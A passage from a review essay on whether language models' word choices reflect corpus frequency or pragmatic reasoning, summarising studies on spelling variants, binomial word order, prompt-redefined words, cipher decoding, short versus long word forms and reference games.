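When the word just before was American, T5 gave a British spelling a 14% chance; when that word was British, the chance rose to 61%. In C4, T5's training corpus, the corresponding rates are 9% and 62%, so T5 responded to the cue about as the corpus would lead us to expect. Someone who had recognised the text as British and wanted to be consistent would presumably choose the British spelling nearly every time. When the words were further apart, T5 was less consistent than its corpus.

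The preference for matching spellings also did not extend reliably to invented words with British or American endings. This suggests that T5 had mostly learned which spellings occur together and had not learned a general rule about British text. GPT-2 showed similar limits. Both models are from 2020 or earlier, and the larger models in Nayeem and Rafiei's study may well respond more strongly to a spelling earlier in the text.

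An earlier spelling in a text is only an indirect cue about who will read it. Messages from British users would be more informative, because the person who wrote the message will also read the reply. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) compared the features of messages in several varieties of English with those of ChatGPT's replies. The replies kept one feature of the British messages, the "-s" in "it sounds like", 96% of the time. Americans use it too, so this does not show adaptation to a British reader. The replies kept distinctive words from African American English, such as "bae", only 4% of the time. It is unclear whether a considerate writer would use these words, because a user may not want a chatbot to copy their slang.

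A better test would be to tell the model that a letter is going to a colleague in Leeds, without using British spelling or giving any instruction about language, and measure whether "colour" becomes more likely. Nayeem and Rafiei did not try this, and neither did Nielsen and colleagues. Contextual probability could explain even a positive result, since letters that mention Leeds tend to have British spelling.

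### The order of "bread and butter"

Other variants differ only in word order and mean almost the same thing. "Bread and butter" and "butter and bread" name the same foods, but English speakers strongly prefer the first. Linguists call such expressions binomials.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared corpus order with model preference for 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages. They counted both orders in large web corpora and estimated the corpus preference for order AB as

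p_corpus = (n_AB + 0.5) / (n_AB + n_BA + 1)

where n_AB and n_BA are the two counts. The added constants prevent a rare pair from getting a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If a corpus had "bread and butter" 90 times and "butter and bread" 10 times, p_corpus would be 90.5/101, or 0.90.

To measure its preference, the model was given a short opening such as "The phrase goes:", and the probability of each order as the continuation was computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The preference for AB is the probability of AB divided by the sum of the probabilities of both orders. If the model gave "bread and butter" a probability of 0.006 and "butter and bread" 0.004, its preference for "bread and butter" would be 0.60. That preference would be in the same direction as the corpus's but much weaker.

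The six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, showed roughly this pattern. In English, they preferred the more common order in 72% to 82% of cases, but their preferences differed from the corpus by an average of 0.16 to 0.23. They preferred the more common order in 89% to 94% of cases in Chinese, but in only 62% to 69% in Arabic. Many of the Chinese pairs nearly always occur in one order, so a model that strongly prefers that order also gets the strength of the preference right.

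Yang and colleagues took their counts from corpora that may differ considerably from each developer's training data, so these mismatches do not show that the models depart from the data they were trained on. In three of their four openings, they also asked for the usual order, for example with "The more common way to say it is:". The results may therefore reflect a model's ability to identify the conventional order more than the order it would use unprompted.

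The researchers also fitted a linear formula that predicts the strength of the corpus preference from the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on pairs they had not used for fitting. In the best layer, the predictions and the corpus values had a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Apparently, the model's output probabilities do not fully reflect the information it holds about how fixed an order is.

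They then added the direction to the activations, and the model's preferences changed. Adding large positive amounts weakened its preference between the two orders. For "men and women", which they examined more closely, negative amounts also weakened the preference in several languages. If the direction only encoded strength of preference, we would expect one sign to strengthen the preference and the other to weaken it. The intervention shows that the direction affects the choice, but some of that effect may be general disruption.

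### Rare pairs and abstract preferences

When people order a pair of words, they rely partly on the order they have heard most often and partly on general preferences, such as putting short words before long ones and male-coded words before female-coded ones. These preferences matter most for pairs that people have rarely or never heard, while experience matters most for common pairs. If a model has learned the same preferences, they should show most clearly in rare pairs, where frequency is less informative.

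Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested this on 594 English binomials. An earlier model had scored each binomial between 0 and 1 for the order that the abstract tendencies favour, without using the frequency of the pair. Houghton and colleagues took each pair's observed order and overall frequency from Google's word-sequence counts, then computed the log odds of the two orders in eight language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion.

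A regression estimated how strongly the abstract score and the observed order each predicted those log odds, and whether these effects changed with the frequency of the pair. The observed order had a clear effect in every model, and the effect was stronger for common pairs. The abstract score had no detectable effect in any model and did not become more important for rare pairs, even though the set included expressions like "alibis and excuses", some of which a college-age speaker might have heard only once.

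This is better evidence for frequency-based retrieval than the American skew is, because the experiment also tested a rival explanation that the results could have supported. But a pair that is rare for a person may not be rare for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model lacks abstract preferences or has them but does not use them for pairs it has seen. Finding out would require pairs that never occur in a model's training data, and they planned to test such pairs on OLMo, whose data is public.

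They also cite evidence that language models can learn abstract patterns of this kind. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text, and the model still learned that this order is better than "a five beautiful days", apparently by generalising from related phrases. Yao and colleagues (2025) removed the length and animacy tendencies from sentences like "give her the ball" and "give the ball to her", but their models still learned the tendencies from other parts of the text. These models were trained on far less text than commercial ones. The lack of an effect in binomials may therefore mean that each pair appears often enough in large models' training text that they don't need the rule.

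Order has a similar effect in whole sentences. *Olmo and equivalent facts*, from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes research led by Yuan He at Oxford. "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" states the same fact as the sentence with the names reversed. Language models often preferred one version, and the preference tracked what they had seen in pretraining.

### Correlating model probabilities with corpus counts

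Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended this comparison from pairs of variants to whole tasks. They defined distributional memorization as the rank correlation between a language model's output probabilities and those of a model built from corpus counts. A language model can show memorization in this sense without repeating any passage word for word.

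Their count-based model uses pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from the question and one from the answer. It estimates the probability of the answer phrase by dividing the number of times the two phrases occur in the same document by the number of times the question phrase occurs. If "capital of Australia" occurred 1,000 times and shared a document with "Canberra" 300 times, the estimate would be 0.3. The researchers then took the language model's probability for the same answer phrase, given the whole question.

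Spearman's correlation, the measure they used, compares only the rankings. Suppose that the count-based model gives five answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and the language model gives them 0.90, 0.30, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.04. The first list ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. With no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The actual probabilities differ a good deal, but the measure ignores this.

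Wang and colleagues applied it mainly to Pythia, a 2023 family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and a training corpus that researchers can search.

| Task | Correlation with corpus counts | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | above 0.35 at its strongest | rises |
| Exam questions that mostly need knowledge (MMLU) | above 0.25 at its strongest | falls |
| Exam questions that mostly need reasoning (MMLU) | generally weaker | falls |
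| Translation (WMT) | not significant | more phrase pairs that are absent from the corpus |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | not significant | rankings disagree more |

Factual questions therefore show the strongest link to corpus counts, as we would expect if answering them means recalling something from the training text. But the correlation of 0.35 is modest. Its square is about 0.12, so the ranking by counts accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in the language model's ranking.

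The lack of correlation for mathematics is weaker evidence about reasoning than it appears, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. A correlation can also be low because the count-based model counts the wrong phrases. It would not detect a language model drawing on a familiar solution written in different words.

A high correlation shows that corpus counts help predict which outputs a model gives high probability to, but not that the model retrieved them. Well-known facts appear often in text, and someone who checked every answer carefully would also be surer of the well-known ones. A pragmatic speaker can also favour common words, so a correlation between corpus counts and a model's use of "forest" and "woods" would not rule out that the model takes the reader into account.

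Wang and colleagues recognised that they had found only correlations, so they looked for causal evidence. For each test question, they took up to 50 training documents that contained the relevant phrases. They then used gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, to estimate how much each document would have improved the model's answer. The estimated influence was largest for trivia and smallest for translation, which matches the correlations, although the sample of documents was small.

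They also had GPT-4o rewrite the task instructions to resemble the training text more or less closely. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 29.8% with the less familiar one. In mathematics, it scored slightly higher with the less familiar wording, at 3.1% against 2.5%, but both scores are too low for the difference to mean much.

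In a later study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the correlation during training. They used a different count-based model, which predicts each token from the longest preceding stretch of text that also occurs in the corpus. On trivia questions, the correlation between Pythia and this model rose early in pretraining, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy kept improving after the peak.

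The later gains must have come from something these counts do not capture. Li and colleagues attribute them to the use of longer contexts. In 72% of cases, the count-based model matched at most four tokens, so it could not follow a pattern that depends on several sentences. A language model can follow such a pattern, but its choice may still reflect how often similar contexts led to the same word.

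## Words redefined in the prompt

In the spelling and word-order studies, both forms were acceptable, so a model could produce the common one without making an error. But if a prompt redefines a word, for example by stating that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple", a model that gives the usual translation will be wrong.

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine models this kind of task. They chose 150 Mandarin nouns from five groups: animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. Each group had ten common nouns, ten of medium frequency and ten rare ones, based on a Chinese corpus of about 404 million words. In each prompt, they asked the model to translate one sentence into English and gave the sentence's noun a new meaning from another group. Half the sentences suited the familiar meaning, as in "I became a ___ many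 years after graduating", and half suited the new one, as in "These ___ are ripe enough to eat".

The models were GPT-5.5 and two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek LLM and Gemma 3. Those four families date from 2024 and 2025, and anyone can download their weights. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering. Of 54,000 responses, 75.1% contained only the meaning supplied in the prompt and 19.0% contained only the familiar one. The rest contained both or neither.

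Overall frequency can't account for the 75%, since people hardly ever translate the word for "programmer" as "apple", but contextual probability can. Documents that define a term usually go on to use it as defined, and a model may also repeat "apple" because the word is already in the prompt. An experiment can distinguish copying from an attempt to do what the user wants only if the prompt also mentions a meaning that the user doesn't want.

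### Telling a model to ignore the definition

Wu and colleagues presented every definition in five ways, one of which asked the model to ignore it.

| How the prompt presented the definition | Responses with the supplied meaning |
|---|---|
| Use this lexicon even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82.0% |
| Part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% |
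| A rule in a language game | 71.7% |
| Use what you know about Mandarin and ignore any new rule | 59.7% |

A model that only repeated words from the prompt would score about the same in every row, because the definition never changed. The range of 25 points shows that the wording around the definition mattered. But seven of the nine models still used the supplied meaning in most of their responses when the prompt told them to ignore it. The models also followed the definition less often in the game than in the bare entry, although someone who sets up a game presumably wants the other player to follow its rules.

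The instruction to ignore the definition could have been clearer. The prompt mentioned "any newly created lexical rule" and then stated the definition without calling it such a rule. A reader could take the definition as a fact about Mandarin that the user was adding, so some of the responses may come from misreading the request.

In every model family, the larger model used the meaning given in the prompt more often than the smaller one. For Qwen3, the smaller model used it 56.7% of the time and the larger model 88.4%. The table shows results for the other models, with separate figures for the two opposite instructions.

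| Model (billions of parameters) | All prompts | Told to ignore | Told to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM (7) | 24.7% | 21.5% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek LLM (67) | 61.7% | 51.1% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 82.2% | 66.1% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 85.3% | 52.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 (70) | 94.5% | 84.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (undisclosed) | 84.3% | 29.1% | 99.8% |

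Larger models used the supplied meaning more often, even though they hold more information about ordinary usage. This doesn't mean that they served the user better. The larger Gemma model responded almost identically to opposite instructions. The smaller one used the supplied meaning less often overall, but its responses to the two instructions differed by 27 points. GPT-5.5's responses differed by 71 points.

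When GPT-5.5 was told to ignore the definition, it used the supplied meaning in 2.3% of responses if the sentence suited the familiar meaning, and in 55.8% if the familiar meaning would have produced something like "these programmers are ripe enough to eat". A considerate translator might do the same, suspecting that the user wanted a sensible sentence. But contextual probability explains this result equally well, because "ripe enough to eat" makes the name of a fruit more probable.

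Avoiding nonsense does not fully explain why the models use supplied meanings. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues took both meanings from the same group, for example redefining "rabbit" as "crocodile" in a sentence about a biology class, where either animal would fit. The models still used the supplied meaning in 79.6% of responses.

### Common words resist more

In the first experiment, the models used the supplied meaning in 70.9% of responses for common Mandarin words, 75.3% for medium-frequency words and 79.0% for rare ones. After allowing for the other factors, the odds of the supplied meaning were about twice as high for a rare word as for a common one. Frequency-based retrieval would produce this pattern, because a model has more evidence for the usual translation of a common word. But the effect is modest, since the share differed by only 8 percentage points between common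 and rare words, compared with 22 between sentences that suited the familiar meaning (64.3%) and those that suited the supplied one (85.9%).

The frequency of the output word, which Wu and colleagues estimated from the Mandarin equivalent of each supplied English word, made no significant difference. The share ranged only from 74.0% to 76.0% across the three frequency bands. If overall frequency decided the output, a model should accept "car" as a new meaning more readily than "forklift". However, the supplied word was already in the prompt, which makes it more probable whether it is common or rare. Frequency could matter more when a model has to produce "forest" or "woods" without being given either word.

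The two results are also hard to separate because common Mandarin words tend to have common English translations. The resistance of common words could therefore come partly from the frequency of the familiar English word, which the experiment did not vary independently as it did the frequency of the supplied word.

Counting finished translations also misses cases where the model nearly used the familiar meaning. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, looked at probabilities instead. In one prompt, a glossary defined "doctor" as "forest", and the model had to complete a statement about a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. A comparison prompt gave the same definition to a word with little meaning of its own. Both prompts had the same requested answer, "forest", and the same competing answer suggested by the familiar meaning, "hospital", so the overall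 frequency of these answers could not explain a difference between the prompts. The familiar meaning of "doctor" still affected the answers' relative probabilities after the redefinition.

### Tentative and repeated definitions

Wu and colleagues also replaced "means" with "may mean". The share of answers using the supplied meaning fell from 75.1% to 57.3%. It fell by 25 points where the sentence suited the familiar meaning, but by only 11 where it suited the new one. A careful reader would respond in much the same way, using the sentence to judge whether a tentative definition applies. Writers presumably do this too, so a model could have learned the pattern from their texts.

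Repeating the definition tests the effect of frequency within the prompt. With five copies in a row, the models used the supplied meaning 71.7% of the time, slightly less than with one copy. A program that simply added up evidence from nearby words would have used it more often with each repetition. For GPT-5.5 in the language game, with sentences that suited the familiar meaning, the share fell from 93.7% to 30.8%. Position had a larger effect than number. With one copy before the task and another after the sentence, the overall share was 86.6%.

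Switching on reasoning had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5.5's output then depended almost entirely on what the user had asked for. It never used only the supplied meaning when told to ignore it, and it used that meaning in more than 99% of responses under each of the other four presentations. The two Qwen3 models used the supplied meaning in about 99% of all responses, including nearly all of those where the prompt said to ignore it. A chain of thought can evidently help a model follow an instruction, but it doesn't always. The models differed in how they reasoned and how much they could write, so this comparison can't establish why reasoning affected them differently.

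### When the right answer is improbable

When a prompt redefines a word, the instruction conflicts with the word's common usage. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether common usage also interferes when a model has to follow a whole procedure. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. Each message has only one correct decoding, however probable it is as English. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

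McCoy and colleagues explained this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and P(output) is how probable the answer is as text. The rule has the same form as the speaker's rule in the RSA model, except that fit to the cipher replaces the listener. If the model could decode perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of 0, and its probability as text would not matter. When the decoding is uncertain, the model is more likely to produce answers that are probable as text.

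In one message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". The two words differ by one letter, both in English and in the cipher. Suppose the model's decoding favours "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 20 times as probable in that sentence. The combined odds for "chanted" are then 9 to 20, so the model would probably write "changed". If the decoding favoured "chanted" by 999 to 1, the combined odds would be 999 to 20, and the model would very probably write the correct word, even though the frequency of both words stayed the same.

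GPT-4 decoded at least half the shift-cipher messages correctly for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common in web text, but fewer than 3% for every other shift. A person who knows the method can apply it to any shift. This gap is stronger evidence of reliance on familiar material than a correlation with corpus counts, because the tasks were equally complex but differed in how common they were.

Reasoning models narrowed the gap but did not close it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to write a chain of thought. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. When it formed acronyms from the second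 letters of words instead of the first, it was still right 99.9% of the time but wrote far more reasoning tokens.

Tests from 2025 also found improvement alongside reliance on plausible text. In *CipherBank* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.7 across several kinds of cipher, compared with 17.8 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. The models generally did better on text with recognisable patterns, and they tended to complete half-decoded fragments with plausible language instead of applying the rule. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes cases where GPT-4o wrote a correct chain of steps but gave a wrong final answer. In such cases, the chain of thought is a poor record of what determined the output. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors.

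In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a model's preferences when it had no evidence to go on. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but the models clearly favoured some over others. The favoured shifts differed from model to model, which suggests that the preferences did not simply reflect how common each shift is on the web.

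### The same question in commoner words

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the question and kept the answer the same, whereas the cipher tests varied the probability of the answer. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems in more common and less common words, and kept only the versions that three people all judged to have the same meaning. With common wording, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 71.5% for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. All three models date from 2024.

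An 8-point difference between problems with identical answers shows that wording affects how well a model solves them. It doesn't show that the model retrieves its answers, since people also find a problem harder when it uses obscure words. The versions with common words may also have been closer to the original problems, which are widely available online and could have been in the models' training data.

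### Rare words and grammatical preferences

A model can give a sentence a low probability and still rank it above an alternative. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) separates a sentence's probability from its ranking by testing minimal pairs with words of different frequencies. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and the same sentence with "these" in place of "this". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

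White and Arase generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns at each of three frequency levels. At the highest level, the content words occur between about three and 300 times per million words of text. The lowest level uses words like "songster", which occur less than once in six million. A model might give the two sentences in a common-word pair log probabilities of −20 and −24, and those in a rare-word pair −35 and −38. The rare words make both sentences far less probable, but the model still gives the acceptable sentence in each pair the higher probability.

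Across seven base models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. In natural logarithms, that makes each word about 13 times less probable. But accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points over the same range. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters had the largest drop, from 78.6% to 76.0%.

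The losses were mostly in pairs that require knowledge of a particular word. To reject "All fitters are toiled by most laymen", a model must have learned that "toil" takes no object, and it sees fewer examples of a rare verb in training. Pairs that depend on visible endings or on agreement, like "this reformist", showed little loss and sometimes improved. Frequency therefore affected some choices through how much the models had learned about a word, but it did not decide most of them.

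In many of these pairs, both sentences contain the same rare words, so the effect of their rarity on probability largely cancels out. The same would be true of rare words around a gap that either "forest" or "woods" could fill. But "forest" and "woods" would still differ in frequency, and that difference could determine which word the model chooses.

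## "Math" or "mathematics": short and long forms

"Math" and "mathematics" name the same subject, but "math" takes less effort to say and "mathematics" is harder to mishear. English has many such pairs, such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee" or "exam" and "examination". Unlike the choice between "colour" and "color", the choice between a short and a long form gives a speaker a reason to think about what the listener already expects, since the short form is safe when the listener can guess the word.

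### Surprisal and the efficiency hypothesis

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. *Cognitive and communicative pressures in natural language* (Mahowald, 2016) gives the example of "to be or not to be", where the last "be" has a surprisal close to 0. In "to be or not to kumquat", "kumquat" would have a very high surprisal.

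A meaning also has a surprisal, calculated from the total probability of the words that express it. Suppose that after "Susan was very bad at algebra, so she hated", "math" has a probability of 0.4 and "mathematics" has a probability of 0.1. The meaning then has a probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is 1 bit. After "Susan introduced herself to me as someone who loved", the two probabilities might add up to 1/64, for a surprisal of 6 bits.

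According to the efficiency hypothesis, speakers use shorter forms for meanings with low surprisal. A long word takes more effort to say, but the listener is more likely to recognize it if some of the sound is lost. When the context already makes the meaning predictable, the extra syllables are mostly unnecessary. One version of the hypothesis adds that speakers try to convey information at an even rate. With "math" in the first sentence and "mathematics" in the second, the rates are 1 and 1.5 bits per syllable. If the speaker swaps the words, the rates are 0.25 and 6.

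The hypothesis depends on some risk of mishearing, which the simplest RSA model leaves out.

### Does word length follow frequency or predictability?

The linguist George Zipf observed in 1935 that frequent words tend to be short, and attributed this to a preference for less effort. In 2011, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson reported that a word's average predictability in context correlates with its length more strongly than its frequency does. Frequency and predictability are hard to separate because frequent words are usually also more predictable.

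Ferrer i Cancho and Moscoso del Prado Martín objected that the correlation may mean little, since random typing also produces it. If someone hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, any particular three-letter word will appear 27 times as often as any particular four-letter word, even though nobody is communicating. Mahowald replied that in random typing, frequency and predictability are the same, because earlier keystrokes don't affect later ones. Random typing therefore can't explain why word length tracks predictability more closely than frequency. He also pointed out that people, unlike a random typist, store and reuse words.

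His own experiments suggest that ease of reuse contributes to the link between word length and frequency. He asked people to write a science fiction story about twelve creatures with invented names of 2 to 12 letters. The 59 participants in the final sample used the short names more often, mainly because they were more likely to repeat a short name once they had used it. This also happened in a second experiment, with 68 participants, where he set the story's length in characters so that short words did not help people finish sooner. The length of a word can therefore affect how often people use it, as well as the reverse.

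Correlations across a whole vocabulary also mix words with very different meanings and grammatical roles. Pairs like "math" and "mathematics" avoid this problem. Mahowald and colleagues compared 22 pairs in Google's web counts, using the two preceding words as the context. The long forms had an average surprisal of 9.21 and the short forms 6.90. The short forms were also more frequent overall, but in a regression, the long forms' surprisal was still 1.45 higher at equal frequency.

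This comparison uses the surprisal of each form, not of the meaning they share. "Exam" has a low surprisal after "the final" partly because "final exam" is a set phrase. Low surprisal may therefore reflect a habit of using the short form there and be only weak evidence that the listener could guess the meaning.

### People's choices after predictive openings

Mahowald and colleagues addressed this in an experiment published in 2013. They gave 58 native English speakers sentence openings and two possible endings, such as "math" and "mathematics", and asked which sounded more natural. Each pair of words had a predictive opening, like the one about algebra, and a neutral one. The researchers matched the openings for length and avoided set phrases. A separate group of 80 people had filled in the endings freely. They gave one of the two target words 52.4% of the time after predictive openings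 and 1.6% of the time after neutral ones.

The participants chose the short form in 67% of cases after predictive openings and 56% after neutral ones. Both this difference and the general preference for the short form were statistically significant. Mahowald concluded that speakers actively choose shorter words when the context predicts the meaning. But the participants judged written sentences, so the experiment measures what sounds natural to them more directly than what they would say.

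### Formal and casual sentences

Jacobs and MacDonald (2022), in *A chimpanzee by any other name*, questioned whether the two forms are interchangeable. "Chimp" is more casual than "chimpanzee", and someone who writes "Primatologists hypothesize that" has already adopted a formal style. The sentence's style, rather than how much the listener can predict, could therefore explain the choice. They also pointed out that the 2013 experiment may have used as few as one set of openings per pair, so the result could depend on quirks of those sentences.

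They wrote ten sentences for each of 38 pairs, five meant to suit the short form and five the long one. Ninety students marked their preference on a sliding scale. They used a neural language model to calculate the combined probability of the two forms, given the words before the gap. The surprisal calculated from this probability did not predict the students' preferences.

Students preferred the short form more often when the other words in the sentence were common, and the link was stronger when the calculation included words after the gap. A speaker can't have used later words to judge what the listener expects at the gap, but a formal or casual style affects the whole sentence.

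Jacobs and MacDonald then trained a classifier to predict the students' choices from a numerical summary of the sentence with the target word hidden. It predicted the preferences for each pair when tested on pairs it had not seen in training. It also helped predict which form writers and speakers had used in real sentences from a large corpus of American English.

Their experiment does not refute the earlier one. They designed their sentences to favour one form or the other, which probably made style vary widely, and they did not deliberately vary predictability as Mahowald and colleagues had. Other researchers have replicated the effect of predictive contexts with different words and in other languages. *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task* found it with an invented language, whose words have no history of formal or casual use. Both predictability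 and style probably affect human choices, and a test on language models needs to separate them.

### The same choice for ChatGPT and Vicuna

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave the 2013 task to two chatbots, ChatGPT (the 15 December 2022 version) and Vicuna, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT. They presented each item 1,000 times. The number of items is unclear because the methods section gives 40 but describes two blocks of ten, and the conference version (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2024) gives 20.

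| | Short form after predictive openings | Short form after neutral openings | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2013 experiment) | 67% | 56% | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT | 26% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Vicuna | 31% | 31% | 1.0 |

Neither model chose the short form significantly more often after predictive openings, and Cai and colleagues concluded that both differ from people in this respect. This seems right for Vicuna, because the reported estimate and standard error suggest that its odds ratio is probably between about 0.6 and 1.3, below the 1.6 found in people.

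The evidence on ChatGPT is much weaker. The same calculation gives a range from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as the human effect. Cai and colleagues described the experiment as well powered, but repeating an item 1,000 times only measures the response to that item more precisely. It doesn't show how the model would respond to other pairs, which is the main source of uncertainty with only 20 or 40 items.

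The word-length task was one of twelve experiments on language use. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten and Vicuna in seven. For example, both tended to reuse the structure of a recent sentence and guessed the gender of invented names from their endings. The other task both failed was using the number of poachers in a story to decide whether the hunter or the poacher had the rifle in "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle".

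These totals depend on statistical significance, which can be misleading about the size of an effect. In another experiment, a user introduced themselves as a speaker of American or British English and asked for the word that matched a definition. ChatGPT gave the American word, such as "apartment" instead of "flat", 93% of the time to Americans and 91% to Britons. This 2-point difference was significant and counted as human-like, while the 6-point difference in the word-length task did not count. Vicuna adapted to the user much more, with rates of 88% and 65%. Contextual probability could explain this adaptation, since the introductions also mentioned New York or London.

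### Possible reasons for the weak effect

ChatGPT chose the long form in at least 74% of cases and Vicuna in 69%, which suggests that a failure to shorten predictable words does not come from simply producing the more common form. Short forms tend to be more frequent, so a model that followed overall frequency would presumably choose them in most cases.

The result is also hard to explain by contextual probability. More predictable words tend to be shorter in large collections of text, so Cai and colleagues expected the models to have learned this pattern in training. A human-like result would therefore have been weak evidence of pragmatic reasoning.

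Cai and colleagues suggest tokenization as one explanation. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "roach" into "ro" and "ach", but "cockroach" into "cock" and "roach". A model that receives such different tokens may not treat the two words as versions of each other. Tokens also don't directly encode a word's length in letters or syllables. "Math" and "mathematics" may each be a single token, in which case the long form takes a model no more steps to write.

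They also mention that ChatGPT seems to avoid short forms in general. Preference training is a plausible cause, if raters favoured a slightly formal style. Vicuna could have acquired the same tendency from ChatGPT's conversations. Cai and colleagues did not test the models as they were before this training, so the cause remains uncertain. A strong preference for formal words could also hide sensitivity to context, just as a large difference in frequency would hide it in the earlier example of "forest" and "woods".

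The task format may have added to this. The prompt listed both words and asked which "best completes the sentence", with an example in which a boy goes to the park to fly either a plane or a kite. One word fits that example better, which could lead a model to look for the more correct answer even when both are correct. The people in the 2013 experiment judged which word sounded more natural. Neither the models nor the people were writing to anyone, so they had no practical reason to save a listener's time. Models may also choose differently in ordinary writing than when a prompt asks them to pick a word.

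### Tests on later models

ChatGPT and Vicuna are now old models. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes the word-length task in a benchmark of 20 later models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each model's score measures how closely its distribution of answers matches that of human participants, where 100 is a perfect match. Scores on this task ranged from 47 to 68. GPT-4o scored highest, just above GPT-3.5 at 66.

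These scores don't show whether predictive openings made short forms more likely. A model that chose between the two forms by tossing a coin would ignore the context, yet it would score about 99 by this formula (with base-2 logarithms) when compared with the average human rates of 67% and 56%. A model with ChatGPT's rates of 26% and 20% would score about 89, because its rates are further from the human ones overall. Real scores are lower because people's preferences vary from pair to pair, but the same problem applies.

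No published replication of the original comparison appears to use models from 2025 or 2026. A new test could leave out the list of options and measure the probability of each form as the next word after an opening. This takes some care because many tokenizers mark where a word begins but not where it ends, as Pimentel and Meister (2024) explain in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. Suppose a tokenizer splits "chimpanzee" into "chimp" and "anzee", and the model gives "chimp" a probability of 0.10 as the next token. If "anzee" follows 60% of the time and a new word the other 40%, the probability of "chimpanzee" is 0.06 and that of the complete word "chimp" is 0.04. Someone who took 0.10 as the probability of the word "chimp" would wrongly conclude that the model prefers the short form.

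Pimentel and Meister found this error in many recent studies. Correcting it changed the measurements in an earlier analysis of word length and efficiency, but not its conclusions. The error could matter more in a test of short and long forms, because the short word is often the beginning of the long one.

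## Choosing a word so that a listener can pick out the target

In a reference game, a speaker describes a target so that a listener can pick it out from other objects, and the description is good if the listener succeeds. The speaker's goal is known, unlike the original writer's goal in the gap-filling tests, and there is a listener, unlike in the tests with "math" and "mathematics". Researchers can also change which words are useful by changing the other objects. In the earlier example, "forest" became more useful when a small wood came into view, although its frequency stayed the same.

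### Descriptions of furniture

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, gave such a game to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They took the objects from TUNA, a corpus built for research on how speakers refer to things. Each game has seven pieces of furniture that vary in type, colour, size and orientation. In the prompt, they described the pieces in phrases such as "a large, grey chair facing forwards", identified the target and asked the model to describe it in as few words as possible.

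To test how the model ranked a range of descriptions, the researchers prepared about 130 for each of 2,940 games. Roughly 100 came from a rule that combined features of the objects in the game into phrases like "a green thing", and many of these did not fit the target. The other 30 were the descriptions to which the model assigned the highest probability. The model's score for a description was the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

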